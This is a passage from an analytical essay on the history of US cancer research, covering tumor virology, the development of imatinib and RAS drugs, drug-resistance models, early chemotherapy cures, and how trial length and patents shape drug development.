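Viruses do cause some human cancers, and Epstein–Barr virus was already a suspect when the program began. Researchers identified HTLV-1, which causes a rare leukemia, in 1980 and the two main papillomaviruses behind cervical cancer in 1983 (*Viral oncogenesis in cancer*, 2025). A vaccine against those papillomaviruses arrived in 2006, so the original plan eventually worked for one important cancer. But most cancers in the United States have no viral cause, so no vaccine of this kind could have prevented them.

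### How tumor viruses led to the first cancer genes

Tumor virology's great discovery was that the genes behind cancer are normal genes that have gone wrong. *Cancer Genes* (Vogt, 2026) explains how the discovery happened. Vogt was one of the four scientists who made it, so his account is well informed but hardly detached.

Rous's chicken virus sometimes lost its ability to cause cancer but could still infect cells and multiply. Researchers found that the cancer-causing form had a longer strand of RNA. The extra piece contained a gene, now called *src*, that the virus needed to turn cells cancerous but not to reproduce.

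Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Vogt wanted to know where *src* had come from. They used reverse transcriptase to copy the cancer-causing virus's RNA into single strands of DNA, then mixed these copies with RNA from the harmless form. Copies of the genes that the two viruses shared stuck to the matching RNA, and the researchers removed them. This left a small amount of DNA that matched only *src*. When they mixed it with DNA from healthy, uninfected birds, it stuck to matching DNA there too.

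The virus had picked up the gene from a bird cell. Huebner and his colleague George Todaro had proposed in 1969 that cells inherit dormant virus genes that can cause cancer when something switches them on. The *src* experiment showed nearly the reverse, that a virus can carry a gene taken from a cell. Anything that damages such a gene, including smoke or a copying error, might therefore cause cancer without a virus. The four published their result in 1976, the year by which Lasker's allies had hoped for the cure.

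More money could not easily have produced this result before 1970. The experiment needed reverse transcriptase, which nobody had discovered, the harmless form of the virus, and a reliable way to tell the two forms apart. After 1970 the work took about six years, and extra laboratories might have shortened that time somewhat.

People disagree about how much credit the virus program deserves. Rauscher, who had once run it, wrote in 1991 that the discovery of cancer genes might be among its most important legacies. Baker quotes James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, as saying in 1982 that the public's view of the program as a failure was "unfair". But one well-known virologist told Wade in 1971 that the field would be almost as far along without most of the contract work. That was five years before the *src* result, too early to judge what the program's tools would be used for.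 The program's most useful contribution was probably its supply of purified viruses, cells and test materials, which Zinder's committee wanted to keep and make available to everyone.

The same research also helped against AIDS, a benefit that cancer statistics don't measure. Doctors reported the first cases in 1981, and scientists identified the virus two years later. Casadevall and Fang attribute this speed to decades of work on retroviruses, the family that includes both HIV and Rous's virus. The first AIDS drug, AZT, was a compound that a chemist had made in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment.

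### From the Philadelphia chromosome to imatinib

Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, did more than any other drug to transform the treatment of chronic myeloid leukemia. It came 41 years after the first clue.

| Date | Step | What it needed | Could more money have brought it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Peter Nowell and David Hungerford notice an unusually short chromosome, the "Philadelphia chromosome", in patients' leukemia cells | Better ways to see human chromosomes | It came before the surge |
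| 1973 | Janet Rowley shows that chromosomes 9 and 22 have swapped pieces | The 1960 finding; new stains that show bands on chromosomes | Slightly; the stains were only a few years old |
| 1980 | Researchers show that the cancer protein of a mouse leukemia virus is a tyrosine kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on | The virus, isolated in 1970 | Probably |
| 1982–1985 | Researchers find that the human version of the virus's gene, *ABL*, has moved to chromosome 22 and joined a gene called *BCR* | The 1973 finding, the virus's gene and gene cloning | Only once gene cloning existed |
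| 1990 | Researchers show that the joined gene gives mice a similar leukemia | The joined gene | Perhaps |
| Early 1990s–1996 | Chemists make imatinib, and Brian Druker and colleagues show that it kills the leukemia cells in the laboratory | A known target; experience in blocking kinases | Probably |
| 1998–2001 | Doctors test it in patients, and US regulators approve it | A drug that works in the laboratory | Perhaps by starting earlier |

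Designing this drug required combining research on human chromosomes with research on a virus that gives mice leukemia. In 1971, a planner who wanted to cure chronic myeloid leukemia would have had no particular reason to fund work on the mouse virus. Broad funding for tumor virology paid for such work anyway, which is a point in favor of spreading money widely when nobody knows what will matter.

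Money could have helped most near the end. By 1985 scientists knew the target, but the disease struck only a few thousand Americans a year, so drug companies had little commercial reason to hurry. A public program that paid for the chemistry might have saved several years. It could have done little to shorten the years before gene cloning, which biologists developed in the 1970s largely for other purposes.

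### From the RAS gene to the first RAS drugs

Research on animal viruses also led to the discovery of RAS, the family of genes most often mutated in human cancer. Turning this discovery into a drug took much longer.

| Date | Step | What it needed | Could more money have brought it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1967 | Jennifer Harvey and Werner Kirsten isolate two viruses that cause tumors in rodents | Earlier work on mouse viruses | They came before the surge |
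| 1982 | Several laboratories find a mutated human *RAS* gene in bladder cancer cells | The viruses' genes; gene cloning; the *src* result as a guide | Perhaps by a year or two |
| 1980s | Researchers learn that the mutation locks the RAS protein in its active state, and work out the protein's shape | The 1982 finding | Perhaps |
| 1990s–2000s | Companies try to disable RAS by blocking an enzyme that helps it attach to the cell membrane; the drugs largely fail | Knowledge of how RAS works | No; the approach was wrong for the most important form of RAS |
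| 2013 | Kevan Shokat's laboratory finds compounds that bind to one mutant form through a pocket that earlier researchers had missed | The protein's structure; new chemical screening methods | Probably, because many scientists had given up |
| 2021 | US regulators approve sotorasib, the first drug to target RAS directly, for some lung cancers | The 2013 finding | Perhaps |
| 2026 | Daraxonrasib doubles median survival in a large trial in pancreatic cancer | Further chemistry that reaches many RAS mutants | Perhaps |

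According to Vogt, RAS resisted ordinary drug design because its surface seemed to have no suitable pocket for a drug, and because it holds the molecule that activates it so tightly that a drug could not easily take that molecule's place. Chemists got around these problems with compounds that bond permanently to one particular mutant. Daraxonrasib instead attaches first to another protein in the cell, and the two together then bind to RAS.

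The Cancer Letter reported that the daraxonrasib result came from the first phase III trial (the large, final stage of testing) of a RAS inhibitor in pancreatic cancer. Nearly all pancreatic tumors have a RAS mutation, so this is a major advance against one of the deadliest cancers. It is still not a cure, because patients with advanced pancreatic cancer usually live less than a year, and doubling that leaves most of them little time.

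These two histories suggest that ignorance about the cancer cell was only part of the problem in 1971. Getting a drug to patients took 16 years after scientists identified the joined BCR-ABL gene, and 39 years after they found the human RAS mutation. If researchers had been given a full description of both genes in 1971, the leukemia drug would have arrived in 1987 and the first RAS drug in 2010 at the same pace. A crash program might have shortened those delays, but it seems unlikely to have cut either to five years. The chemists of 1971 also lacked many of their successors' tools, so the real delays might have been longer.

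### Objections to the explanation

Doctors could treat some cancers without understanding them. They had cured choriocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the placenta, with a drug in the 1950s, and by 1971 they were starting to cure Hodgkin lymphoma and childhood leukemia. So immature science can't be the whole reason drugs failed against other tumors.

Preventing most lung cancer also did not require understanding the cancer cell, since the danger of smoking was already well known. In November 1973 the NCI's advisory board passed a resolution on smoking and lung cancer and asked for suitable publicity. Four months later, The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution. Better knowledge of biology would not have prevented that. The gaps in the science explain the lack of a general cure by 1976 much better than they explain the continued rise in the death rate.

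A stronger objection is that the surge paid for the missing science. Vincent DeVita, who directed the NCI in the 1980s, wrote in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* that the institute was then supporting half of the molecular biology research in the United States, with only about a quarter of the NIH's budget. Schmidt and Jonathan Rhoads, who had chaired the advisory board, both said most of the money had gone to basic research. All three were defending a program they had helped to run. Still, if they were even roughly right, it is misleading to say the government should have waited for the science to mature before spending the money, because the spending helped it mature.

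Some scientists argued at the time that the opposite was happening and basic research was losing money to the cancer program. The Cancer Letter reported in June 1974 that Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria had said this on national television. Members of the NCI's advisory board partly agreed. The two views may describe different periods, since the NCI was moving money from contracts to grants in the mid-1970s. They also refer to different things, because the NCI could increase its own basic research while other fields lost money to the cancer program.

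### How much delay did poor direction cause?

The NCI's chemotherapy program, like its virus program, was a questionable use of money. Wade reports that the program, whose unwritten motto was "Nothing too stupid to test", had spent some $330 million since 1955 and had missed many of the more useful cancer drugs. The $330 million was about a seventh of everything the NCI had received by 1971.

One insider told Wade that grants could have achieved everything the virus program did under contract for between a sixth and a tenth of the cost. This was an anonymous guess and probably an exaggeration. Even if it was right, the program wasted between $41 million and $44 million of its $49 million budget for fiscal 1972, or about 11% of the NCI's appropriation that year. Losing that share of the money would not by itself turn a five-year project into one that lasts more than fifty. Poor direction could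 have wasted more time than money if it drew good scientists into unproductive research, and another critic Wade cited described a "stampede" in one direction. But research on tumor viruses was productive, since it led to *src*, *ABL* and *RAS*.

Weber (2020), in *Cancer research*, thinks the program had too little direction rather than too much. He admires the Manhattan Project and the wartime laboratory that developed radar for their strict organization, practical goals and tight deadlines, and finds neither such organization nor such deadlines in today's cancer centers. He wants large cancer projects to work in the same way, with separate money for individual scientists to follow their own ideas. The virus program, the obvious precedent, had a practical goal, central control and elaborate plans, but it failed to produce a vaccine. It was too badly managed to be a fair test of a well-run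 project. But better managers would still have been looking for viruses behind cancers that viruses do not cause, and nobody in 1971 had the evidence to show that this was a mistake.

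## Was cancer a harder problem than its advocates believed?

Cancer was a much harder problem than advocates of the war on cancer believed. The cancers that drugs cured in the 1960s were unusually easy to treat, but people took those cures as a sign that cures for other cancers would soon follow. Drugs continued to fail against most solid tumors even after biologists had found many of the genes that drive them.

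A project delayed mainly by immature science has to wait for certain discoveries and can then move quickly. If the problem is instead bigger than anyone supposed, most of the work remains even after the discoveries are made. A larger budget can help a great deal with a problem that is merely big. Suppose a project's backers expect a cure to take 1,000 researcher-years, but it takes 10,000, and the work can all be done in parallel. They hire 200 people and promise success in five years. By the deadline, the staff have done a tenth of the work. They finish in 50 years, but 100 people would have needed 100 years, so doubling the staff saved 50 years even though the project looked like a failure in year five.

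### The first drug cures

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, doctors tried mechlorethamine, a relative of mustard gas, on patients with advanced cancer. Tumors shrank for a few months and then grew back. DeVita and Canellos, in *The Formative Years of Medical Oncology in the United States*, recall how this discouraged the doctors who ran the tests. Other early drugs also gave only brief remissions, except against two rare cancers, choriocarcinoma and Burkitt lymphoma, which a single drug could sometimes cure.

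Howard Skipper, a biomathematician who studied leukemia in mice, helped explain the relapses. He found that a given dose of a drug kills the same share of cancer cells however many there are. If each dose kills 99.9% of them, the first dose cuts a billion cells to a million, the second leaves a thousand and the third leaves one. A patient may seem free of cancer after the first dose, but the remaining million cells will grow back if treatment stops. Skipper also found that animals with more cancer cells at the start were harder to cure. In 1964 he reported curing the mouse leukemia with a combination of drugs.

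At the NCI, Emil Frei and Emil Freireich gave 25 patients with childhood leukemia a four-drug combination called VAMP. The disease became undetectable in 60% of them, and these remissions lasted for years without further treatment. Many doctors considered such combinations too dangerous. Even Sidney Farber, whose optimism had featured in Lasker's advertisement, spoke against them.

DeVita and other NCI doctors then designed a four-drug combination called MOPP for advanced Hodgkin lymphoma. *Systemic Therapy for Advanced-Stage Hodgkin Lymphoma* (Iyengar, Patel and Moskowitz, 2026) reports that the cancer disappeared in 35 of the first 43 patients, and that 68% of patients whose cancer disappeared were still free of disease ten years later. Multiplying the two rates gives a cure rate of about 55%, close to the roughly 50% given in *Treatment Strategies in Advanced-Stage Hodgkin Lymphoma*.

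| Cancer | Before drug combinations | First successful combination | Recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute lymphoblastic leukemia in children | Almost always fatal; single drugs gave brief remissions | VAMP (1964): 60% complete remission, often lasting years | Five-year survival above 90% |
| Advanced Hodgkin lymphoma | Incurable; mechlorethamine gave brief, mostly partial remissions | MOPP (1970): about 80% complete remission, roughly half of patients cured | Long-term survival above 80% |

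*Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment* gives today's leukemia figure and notes that the combination from the early 1960s is still the backbone of treatment. Doctors reached these results before anyone had identified a human cancer gene.

### Why the early cures misled people

Skipper's mice had L1210 leukemia, in which all the cells were dividing. In human solid tumors only about a quarter of the cells are dividing at any time, and most early drugs worked best on dividing cells. The NCI had chosen L1210 in 1955 as its standard test for new compounds, so its screening probably favored drugs that worked against fast-growing leukemias. Burkitt lymphoma also has an unusually high share of dividing cells, which probably explains why a single drug could cure it.

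Hodgkin lymphoma seemed a better guide because it forms lumps in the lymph nodes of adults, and the NCI doctors had chosen it as a stand-in for solid tumors. But Iyengar and colleagues note that malignant cells make up less than 5% of a Hodgkin tumor. The rest is mostly immune cells and supporting tissue. A Hodgkin tumor therefore has far fewer cancer cells than most other tumors of the same size, so by Skipper's rule it should be easier to cure.

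Researchers were also trying drugs on many cancers at once, so they found cures for the easiest ones first. Suppose ten cancers need 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years of work. The first cure comes after ten years, but the average for all ten cancers is 55. Anyone who treats the first success as typical will expect the others far too soon.

Drug combinations cured a few other advanced cancers in the 1970s, including a common type of lymphoma in 1975 and testicular cancer in 1977. But when Canellos and DeVita tested a three-drug combination called CMF against advanced breast cancer, the disease disappeared in only 20% of patients, and they considered even that surprisingly good. Vasan, Baselga and Hyman judge in *A view on drug resistance in cancer* (2019) that the gains from combining chemotherapy drugs had largely leveled off by the end of the century.

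CMF was more useful after surgery, when few cancer cells remained. An Italian trial published in 1976 found that it reduced recurrences of breast cancer. The effect was larger than the one a separate American trial had reported in 1975 for L-PAM, the single drug Rauscher had praised. DeVita and Canellos credit drug treatment after surgery with two-thirds of the fall in American breast cancer deaths. They developed CMF, so they are not neutral, but Goddard and colleagues found that treatment did more than screening to prevent these deaths.

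### What makes most cancers hard to treat

Cancer is more than 100 diseases, and a treatment for one may fail against another even when both involve mutations in the same gene. Drugs that block a mutant protein called BRAF shrink many melanomas but do little against colorectal tumors with a BRAF mutation. Vasan and colleagues explain that the colorectal cells quickly turn on other growth signals, including one that is weak in melanoma. Even after finding the gene, researchers therefore have to repeat some of the work for each organ.

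Cancer cells also differ within a single patient. A growing tumor picks up different mutations in different places, so a sample from one spot can miss a mutation elsewhere. In *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied 20 melanoma patients who were taking a drug that targets BRAF. In some of them, certain tumors shrank while others stayed the same size or grew.

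Many cancers spread before anyone finds them. Doctors usually detect a tumor at about a billion cells, the threshold used in *Dynamics of preventive vs post-diagnostic cancer control using low-impact measures*. By the 1950s surgeons and radiologists had found that more aggressive treatment cured few additional patients, and they suspected that cells had already escaped the original tumor. Havas and colleagues largely blame late detection for the low survival rate in pancreatic cancer. They also cite an estimate that colorectal cancer takes about 28 years to develop from normal tissue, which gives doctors much more time to find and remove early growths.

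Cancer cells are the patient's own cells with altered genes, so most drugs that harm them also harm healthy cells. The designers of MOPP had to leave enough time between doses for the bone marrow to recover, but not enough for the tumor to grow back. The treatment still left nearly all men infertile and raised the risk of other cancers later. Mutations don't clearly separate cancer cells from healthy ones either, because normal skin also contains cells with mutations that can drive cancer.

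Antibiotics can attack parts of bacteria that human cells lack. Drug combinations can cure tuberculosis and often reduce HIV to undetectable levels, but according to Vasan and colleagues, comparable results are the exception for cancer that has spread.

### How a tumor becomes resistant

In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that bacteria can become resistant to a virus by random mutation before they are exposed to it. In the 1950s Lloyd Law found that leukemia cells in mice become resistant to drugs in much the same way, through mutation and selection. *Therapy's Shadow* (Keating, Cambrosio and colleagues, 2013) traces later theories of drug resistance to this work. Advocates of a quick cure therefore had some reason to worry about resistance in 1971, although nobody had yet calculated how likely it was in a human tumor.

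At the end of the 1970s, the Canadian researchers James Goldie and Andrew Coldman offered a simple formula. A tumor starts as one cell, and each division adds one more, so a tumor of N cells has gone through N − 1 divisions. Let u be the chance that a division produces a cell resistant to a particular drug. The chance that a division does not produce one is 1 − u, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − u) multiplied by itself N − 1 times. When u is small, this is almost exactly

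P = exp(−u(N − 1)).

If u, the rate of mutation to drug resistance, is one in a million per cell division, a tumor of 100,000 cells has about a 90% chance of containing no resistant cell. At a million cells the chance is 37%, and at a billion it is almost zero. A million cells take up only about a cubic millimeter (Zandvliet and Teske, 2015, *Mechanisms of Drug Resistance in Veterinary Oncology*), so by the time doctors can find a tumor, it almost certainly has cells that will survive the drug.

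The formula ignores the death of cancer cells, which has two opposing effects. A tumor that loses many cells needs more divisions to reach a given size, so more resistant cells appear, but each of them is also more likely to die before it multiplies. Coldman and Goldie, in *A Stochastic Model for the Origin and Treatment of Tumors*, found that the two effects roughly cancel, so the chance of a cure stays about the same.

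### Why two drugs are better than one

If one cell in a million resists drug A and one in a million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, only one cell in a trillion should resist both. A tumor of a billion cells would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing such a cell. This is a strong reason to give the drugs together.

The real odds are somewhat worse, because a cell that becomes resistant to drug A can leave thousands of descendants, any of which may later become resistant to drug B. Bozic and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for this. The table applies it to two drugs, assuming that mutations causing resistance to each occur at a rate of one in a million and that no cells die before treatment.

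| Cells in the tumor | Chance that no cell resists drug A | Chance that no cell resists both A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 million | 37% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 billion | Practically 0% | 96% |
| 10 billion | Practically 0% | 63% |
| 100 billion | Practically 0% | Under 1% |

Two drugs are very likely to be enough for a tumor of a billion cells, but a tumor of 100 billion would need at least three. This fits Skipper's finding that larger cancers are harder to cure and helps explain why the same drugs can work after surgery but fail in advanced disease.

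These odds depend on no single mutation making a cell resistant to both drugs. Bozic and colleagues assumed that about 50 different mutations can each make a cell resistant to a typical targeted drug, and that each arises about once in a billion divisions. With their figures for cell growth and death, a tumor of 10 billion cells would contain about 140,000 cells resistant to one drug. About two cells would resist both drugs if resistance to each required a separate mutation, but roughly 2,900 would if even one possible mutation caused resistance to both.

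Bozic and colleagues then measured the tumors of 22 patients with advanced cancer and used their model to predict how well drugs would work. A single drug would fail in every patient. Two drugs would have at least a 70% chance of success in each patient, and more than 95% in the eight with the least cancer, if no single mutation could cause resistance to both. If one mutation could, the chance of a cure would be practically zero in 19 patients and between 12% and 32% in the other three. These are predictions rather than treatment results, but they show how much the possibility of such a mutation reduces the chance of a cure.

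Tumors can resist several drugs at once. Some tumor cells make more of a protein called P-glycoprotein, which pumps a wide range of unrelated drugs out of the cell. Adding another drug that the same pump can remove gives little extra protection against resistance.

Doctors can't easily solve the problem by giving the drugs one after another, either. *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer* models giving a second treatment once the first has shrunk the tumor. In the model, the chance of destroying the tumor never exceeds 40% if the tumor starts with more than 100 million cells, a tenth of its usual size at detection.

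### Where the formula goes wrong

The Goldie–Coldman formula explains why one drug rarely cures an advanced cancer, but it makes combinations look too promising. If random mutations were the only obstacle, doctors could cure almost any tumor by adding enough unrelated drugs. But patients can tolerate only so many drugs at once, and many tumors hardly respond to the available ones.

Coldman and Goldie recognized several kinds of resistance that don't require a new mutation and that their model leaves out. Some tumors are insensitive to a drug from the beginning. Cancer cells may also survive in the brain, where many drugs can't reach them, or too far from a blood vessel to receive a full dose. Resting cells can survive a drug that kills dividing cells.

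The formula also ignores how fast a tumor grows. According to Vasan and colleagues, chemotherapy usually can't cure slow-growing tumors, while some fast-growing ones are extremely sensitive to it. Two tumors with the same number of cells and the same mutation rate can therefore have very different chances of being cured.

Evidence from patients gives the theory mixed support. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* explains that Goldie and Coldman recommended alternating drugs rapidly when patients could not take them all together. In a trial of 361 people with Hodgkin lymphoma, doctors gave some patients the drug combination MOPP, some a newer combination called ABVD, and some the two in alternation. After five years, treatment had not failed in 50% of patients given MOPP, 61% of those given ABVD and 65% of those given both in alternation. With about 120 patients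 in each group, the small difference between ABVD alone and the alternating treatment could easily be chance.

A later German trial did better by raising the doses of a seven-drug combination. At five years, 87% of patients were free of treatment failure, compared with 69% on an older regimen. Iyengar and colleagues describe the new regimen as a test of the Goldie–Coldman theory. But Skipper's older work had already given doctors a reason to treat as hard as patients could bear, so the result doesn't show that Goldie and Coldman had the right explanation. Goldie admitted that the theory "makes no statement about specific drugs, combinations, toxicity".

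Finding those drugs was most of the work. Each new combination needed drugs that worked against the particular cancer, failed for different reasons and didn't poison the patient when given together. Knowing the formula in 1971 would have helped a planner understand the task but not complete it quickly.

### What would have counted as a cure?

Advocates of the Act spoke of a cure, the "conquest" of cancer and its elimination as if these were the same goal. DeVita and Canellos describe the program's broader purpose as reducing "the incidence, morbidity, and mortality from cancer". The program could make progress toward that goal every year without ever finishing.

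The date of success depends on which meaning one chooses.

| Possible meaning of "curing cancer" | When the United States reached it |
|---|---|
| Drugs can cure an advanced cancer in adults | By 1970, before the Act |
| Doctors cure most patients with several cancers that were once usually fatal | Late 1970s or 1980s, depending on the cancers chosen |
| Most people diagnosed with cancer live at least five years | Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s |
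| Few people die of cancer | Not reached |
| One treatment cures every cancer | Not reached, and probably impossible |

Doctors also disagree about how to classify patients whose cancer is under control but not gone, such as many people with chronic myeloid leukemia. Von Eschenbach would have counted them as successes in 2003, but someone who read "You can cure cancer" in 1969 would probably have expected the disease to go away for good.

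Because the campaign had promised a single cure, people gave it little credit for curing particular cancers. Advanced Hodgkin lymphoma used to be fatal in most cases, and most patients now survive it. But Hodgkin lymphoma accounts for fewer than 9,000 of the roughly two million cancers diagnosed in the United States each year. Doctors could do the same for dozens of uncommon cancers and still leave most cancer patients without a cure.

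Because the program's goal was vague, neither its critics nor its defenders had to say in advance how many patients doctors would need to cure, or of which cancers. Each side could point to the cancers that supported its case, whether those that still killed people or those that no longer did.

### Did knowing the basics speed up progress?

Biologists had identified many important cancer genes by the 1990s, so the years since are a reasonable test of whether ignorance was the main obstacle. If it was, progress should have sped up once scientists understood the basics. If the obstacle was instead the size of the task, progress should have stayed slow and varied greatly from one cancer to another.

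Progress did speed up in some respects. As the gains from combining older drugs leveled off, treatments based on the new biology began to arrive. Survival doubled among patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, and new drugs transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukemia and melanoma. In one large trial for Hodgkin lymphoma, six-year survival rose from 89% to 94% when doctors replaced one of ABVD's four drugs with an antibody that carries a poison into the malignant cells.

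Cancer research did not move from discovery to application as quickly as physics, where the first atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Scientists found mutated RAS in human cancer in 1982, yet five-year survival for the common type of pancreatic cancer, which mutated RAS usually drives, is still 8%. In 2013 Bozic and colleagues noted that most solid tumors became resistant to targeted drugs within a few months. Immune therapies have since cured some patients with advanced cancer, but in 2019 Vasan and colleagues still considered eventual resistance the norm.

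Ignorance of the genes can't be the whole explanation. By the end of the 1980s scientists knew a main genetic cause of both chronic myeloid leukemia and pancreatic cancer. Five-year survival is now about 70% for the leukemia and 13% for pancreatic cancer, even counting the less dangerous pancreatic tumors. The RAS protein involved in pancreatic cancer was much harder to block, and doctors usually find this cancer late.

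Lack of money is also a weak explanation for the recent record. Mederos and Girgis (2026), in *Federal Funding and Clinical Trial Sponsorship in Pancreatic Cancer*, found that inflation-adjusted NCI spending on pancreatic cancer rose from $78 million in 2003 to about $250 million in 2022. The number of new trials rose from 32 in 2003 to a peak of 94 in 2021. Survival improved much less. However, Mederos and Girgis think much of the federal money went to laboratory research, and Lichtenberg estimates that new ideas take 12 to 24 years to help patients, so some of the benefit may not have appeared yet.

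The early cures, which doctors achieved without knowing any cancer genes, also suggest that some cancers were easier to treat. A defender of the immaturity explanation could fairly reply that basic science includes much more than a list of genes. Scientists in the 1990s still had a lot to learn about how tumors spread and avoid the immune system, and some of the best recent treatments came from learning it. But if every unsolved problem counts as missing basic science, slow progress can never be evidence against immaturity, and calling the science immature means only that the problem is hard. National statistics can't fully separate the two explanations, or rule out a third, that much of the time went to trials and other steps that no discovery could shorten.

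In 1971 nobody could sensibly estimate how much work remained, because nobody knew how many mutations could make a cancer resistant to a drug, or how much a mutation's effects could differ between organs. As researchers learned more about cancer, they solved some problems and discovered others that the original plans had left out.

Missing knowledge is enough to explain why there was no general cure by 1976. It explains less of the delay in the decades after scientists found the main genes, when the difficulty of the disease probably mattered more, especially for cancers like pancreatic cancer. The new RAS drugs should give a clearer answer. If combinations that include daraxonrasib soon give most patients long remissions, the main obstacle was the lack of a good RAS drug. But if resistant cells keep bringing the tumors back, finding a good drug against the right target was only a small part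 of the work.

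## Which steps take years whatever the budget?

Testing a cancer treatment takes years partly because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. This wait may be only a year or two for a drug against advanced cancer, but it can exceed a decade for one that aims to prevent cancer or keep an early tumor from returning. Money can shorten most other steps, including some of the delay people usually attribute to trials.

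### From a mouse experiment to the national death rate

The melanoma drug ipilimumab is a useful example because its effect eventually showed up in national statistics. T cells, which kill infected and abnormal cells, carry a protein called CTLA-4 that restrains them. In 1996 James Allison's laboratory at Berkeley reported that mice rejected tumors after receiving an antibody that blocks CTLA-4. Ipilimumab blocks the same protein in people.

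The typical times below are rough, since they vary widely from drug to drug.

| Step | Ipilimumab | Typical time for a cancer drug | What determines the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 1996–2000 | 2–5 years | Mostly money and staff, though each mouse experiment takes weeks or months |
| Phase I trials, to find a safe dose | From 2000 | 1–2 years | Recruitment, and watching each group for side effects before raising the dose |
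| Phase II trials, to look for signs of benefit | Early 2000s | 2–3 years | Recruitment, and waiting for tumors to shrink or grow |
| Phase III trial, to compare the drug with another treatment | 2004–2010 | 3–6 years, longer for early cancers | Recruitment, and waiting for patients to relapse or die |
| Approval | 2010–2011 | 6–12 months | Regulators' staff and procedures |
| Adoption and effect on deaths | From about 2013 | Several years | Price, insurance and doctors' habits, and then waiting for deaths that no longer happen |

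The melanoma death rate began to fall steeply in 2013, 17 years after the mouse experiment. Ipilimumab doesn't explain all of the decline, because other new melanoma drugs arrived between 2011 and 2014. But the delay is within Lichtenberg's range of 12 to 24 years.

Money could have removed a good part of those 17 years. Allison had trouble finding a company willing to develop ipilimumab. The phase III trial then took four years to recruit 676 patients, even with 125 hospitals in 13 countries. Median survival was 6.4 months in the comparison group and about ten months on ipilimumab, so recruitment took much longer than following a typical patient. A program with plenty of money and an eager sponsor might have finished in eight or nine years, though probably not in five.

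Doctors also wanted to know whether ipilimumab helped people after surgery to remove their melanoma. These patients live much longer, so the answer took longer. A trial of this began in 2008 and showed fewer relapses in 2014, but longer survival only in 2016.

### How much waiting can a bigger trial save?

Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients and will measure how many are alive after five years. Each hospital can recruit ten patients a year.

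| Hospitals | Time to recruit everyone | Earliest complete result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 50 | 2 years | 7 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 6 years |
| 400 | 3 months | 5 years and 3 months |

Increasing the number of hospitals from 25 to 100 saves three years. Going from 100 to 400 saves another nine months, and no number of hospitals can produce a result in less than five years.

Most cancer trials, however, report when enough patients have relapsed or died to show whether the treatments differ, rather than on a fixed date. A larger trial reaches that number sooner. Under a standard formula, the number needed is about 31/(ln h)², where h is the relapse rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one. A trial needs about 630 relapses if the new drug cuts the relapse rate by a fifth (h = 0.8), but only about 65 if it cuts the rate by half.

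The next table applies this to a cancer that returns in 10% of patients a year on the old treatment, assuming everyone joins the trial on the same day.

| Patients | Wait if the drug cuts relapses by about a fifth | Wait if it cuts them by about half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 10 years | 10 months |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 4,000 | Just under 2 years | 2–3 months |
| 8,000 | 10 months | 5 weeks |

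So money can save time even here, if there are enough patients. Fewer than one in ten American adults with cancer joins a treatment trial, so trials for common cancers could recruit more. But finding 8,000 volunteers with Hodgkin lymphoma would be hard, because the United States has fewer than 9,000 new cases a year.

A fast result also leaves out any relapses and harms that come later. If a drug delays relapses by a year without preventing them, its first ten months of results may look the same as a cure's. Some harms take decades to appear, such as the heart disease that affects many survivors of childhood cancer.

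Trials that measure survival take less time when the patients are sicker. Feldman (2026), in *The 5 Most Impactful Phase 3 Cancer Trial Results From September 2026*, describes a trial in small-cell lung cancer that had come back after treatment. Median survival was 10.3 months on the standard drug and 18.5 months on the new one. In a trial of patients with untreated advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the more common type, the figures were 22.6 and 30.8 months.

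### Do companies avoid drugs that need long trials?

A company usually applies for a patent before it tests a drug in people, and the patent lasts 20 years from the application. Before any extension, the company has about 15 years of protected sales if testing and approval take five years, but only about five if they take 15. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer drugs they can test quickly, even if a drug that takes longer to test would do more good.

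The economists Budish, Roin and Williams looked for this effect in cancer research in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015). They collected trials from an NCI registry covering 1973 to 2011 and sorted them by type and stage of cancer. They couldn't measure the length of trials that companies had decided not to run, so they used patients' expected survival instead. A trial that measures survival can finish quickly if most patients die soon.

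One trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread followed them for a median of 12.8 months, while another, in men with localized prostate cancer, needed 9.1 years of follow-up. Across all cancers, researchers ran more trials for patients with less time to live. One trial registry listed roughly 17,000 trials for cancers that had returned and fewer than 500 for prevention.

This pattern doesn't prove that companies were avoiding long trials. Dying patients need new drugs more urgently and may accept greater risks, and drugs for early cancer may be harder to invent. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at blood cancers, for which regulators often accept an earlier sign of benefit, such as a return to normal blood counts. In these cancers, longer patient survival was not associated with less research.

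The drug-development writer Ruxandra Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that regulators relied on early measures in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumors, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. She also cites an estimate that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%.

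Some of that 112% probably has another cause, which is that blood cancers were the first to respond well to drugs and companies like to invest where drugs already work. This less easily explains why the preference for patients with short expected survival disappeared among blood cancers, so that comparison is the better evidence.

Budish and colleagues then estimated that the missing research led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, or about eight months for each of the roughly 1.3 million people diagnosed that year. They calculated how much more research companies would have done without the long delays, and multiplied this by the gain in survival associated with past research. Both figures are uncertain, and gains in survival may have partly led to research rather than resulted from it, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

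If the three economists are right, the need for long trials does more harm than the delay alone, because some of the trials never start. A public program can help by paying for them. The economists found only six drugs that US regulators had approved to prevent cancer, and all six had relied on an early measure of benefit or on publicly funded trials. They also considered subsidies and changes to patents.

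### When an early measure gives the wrong answer

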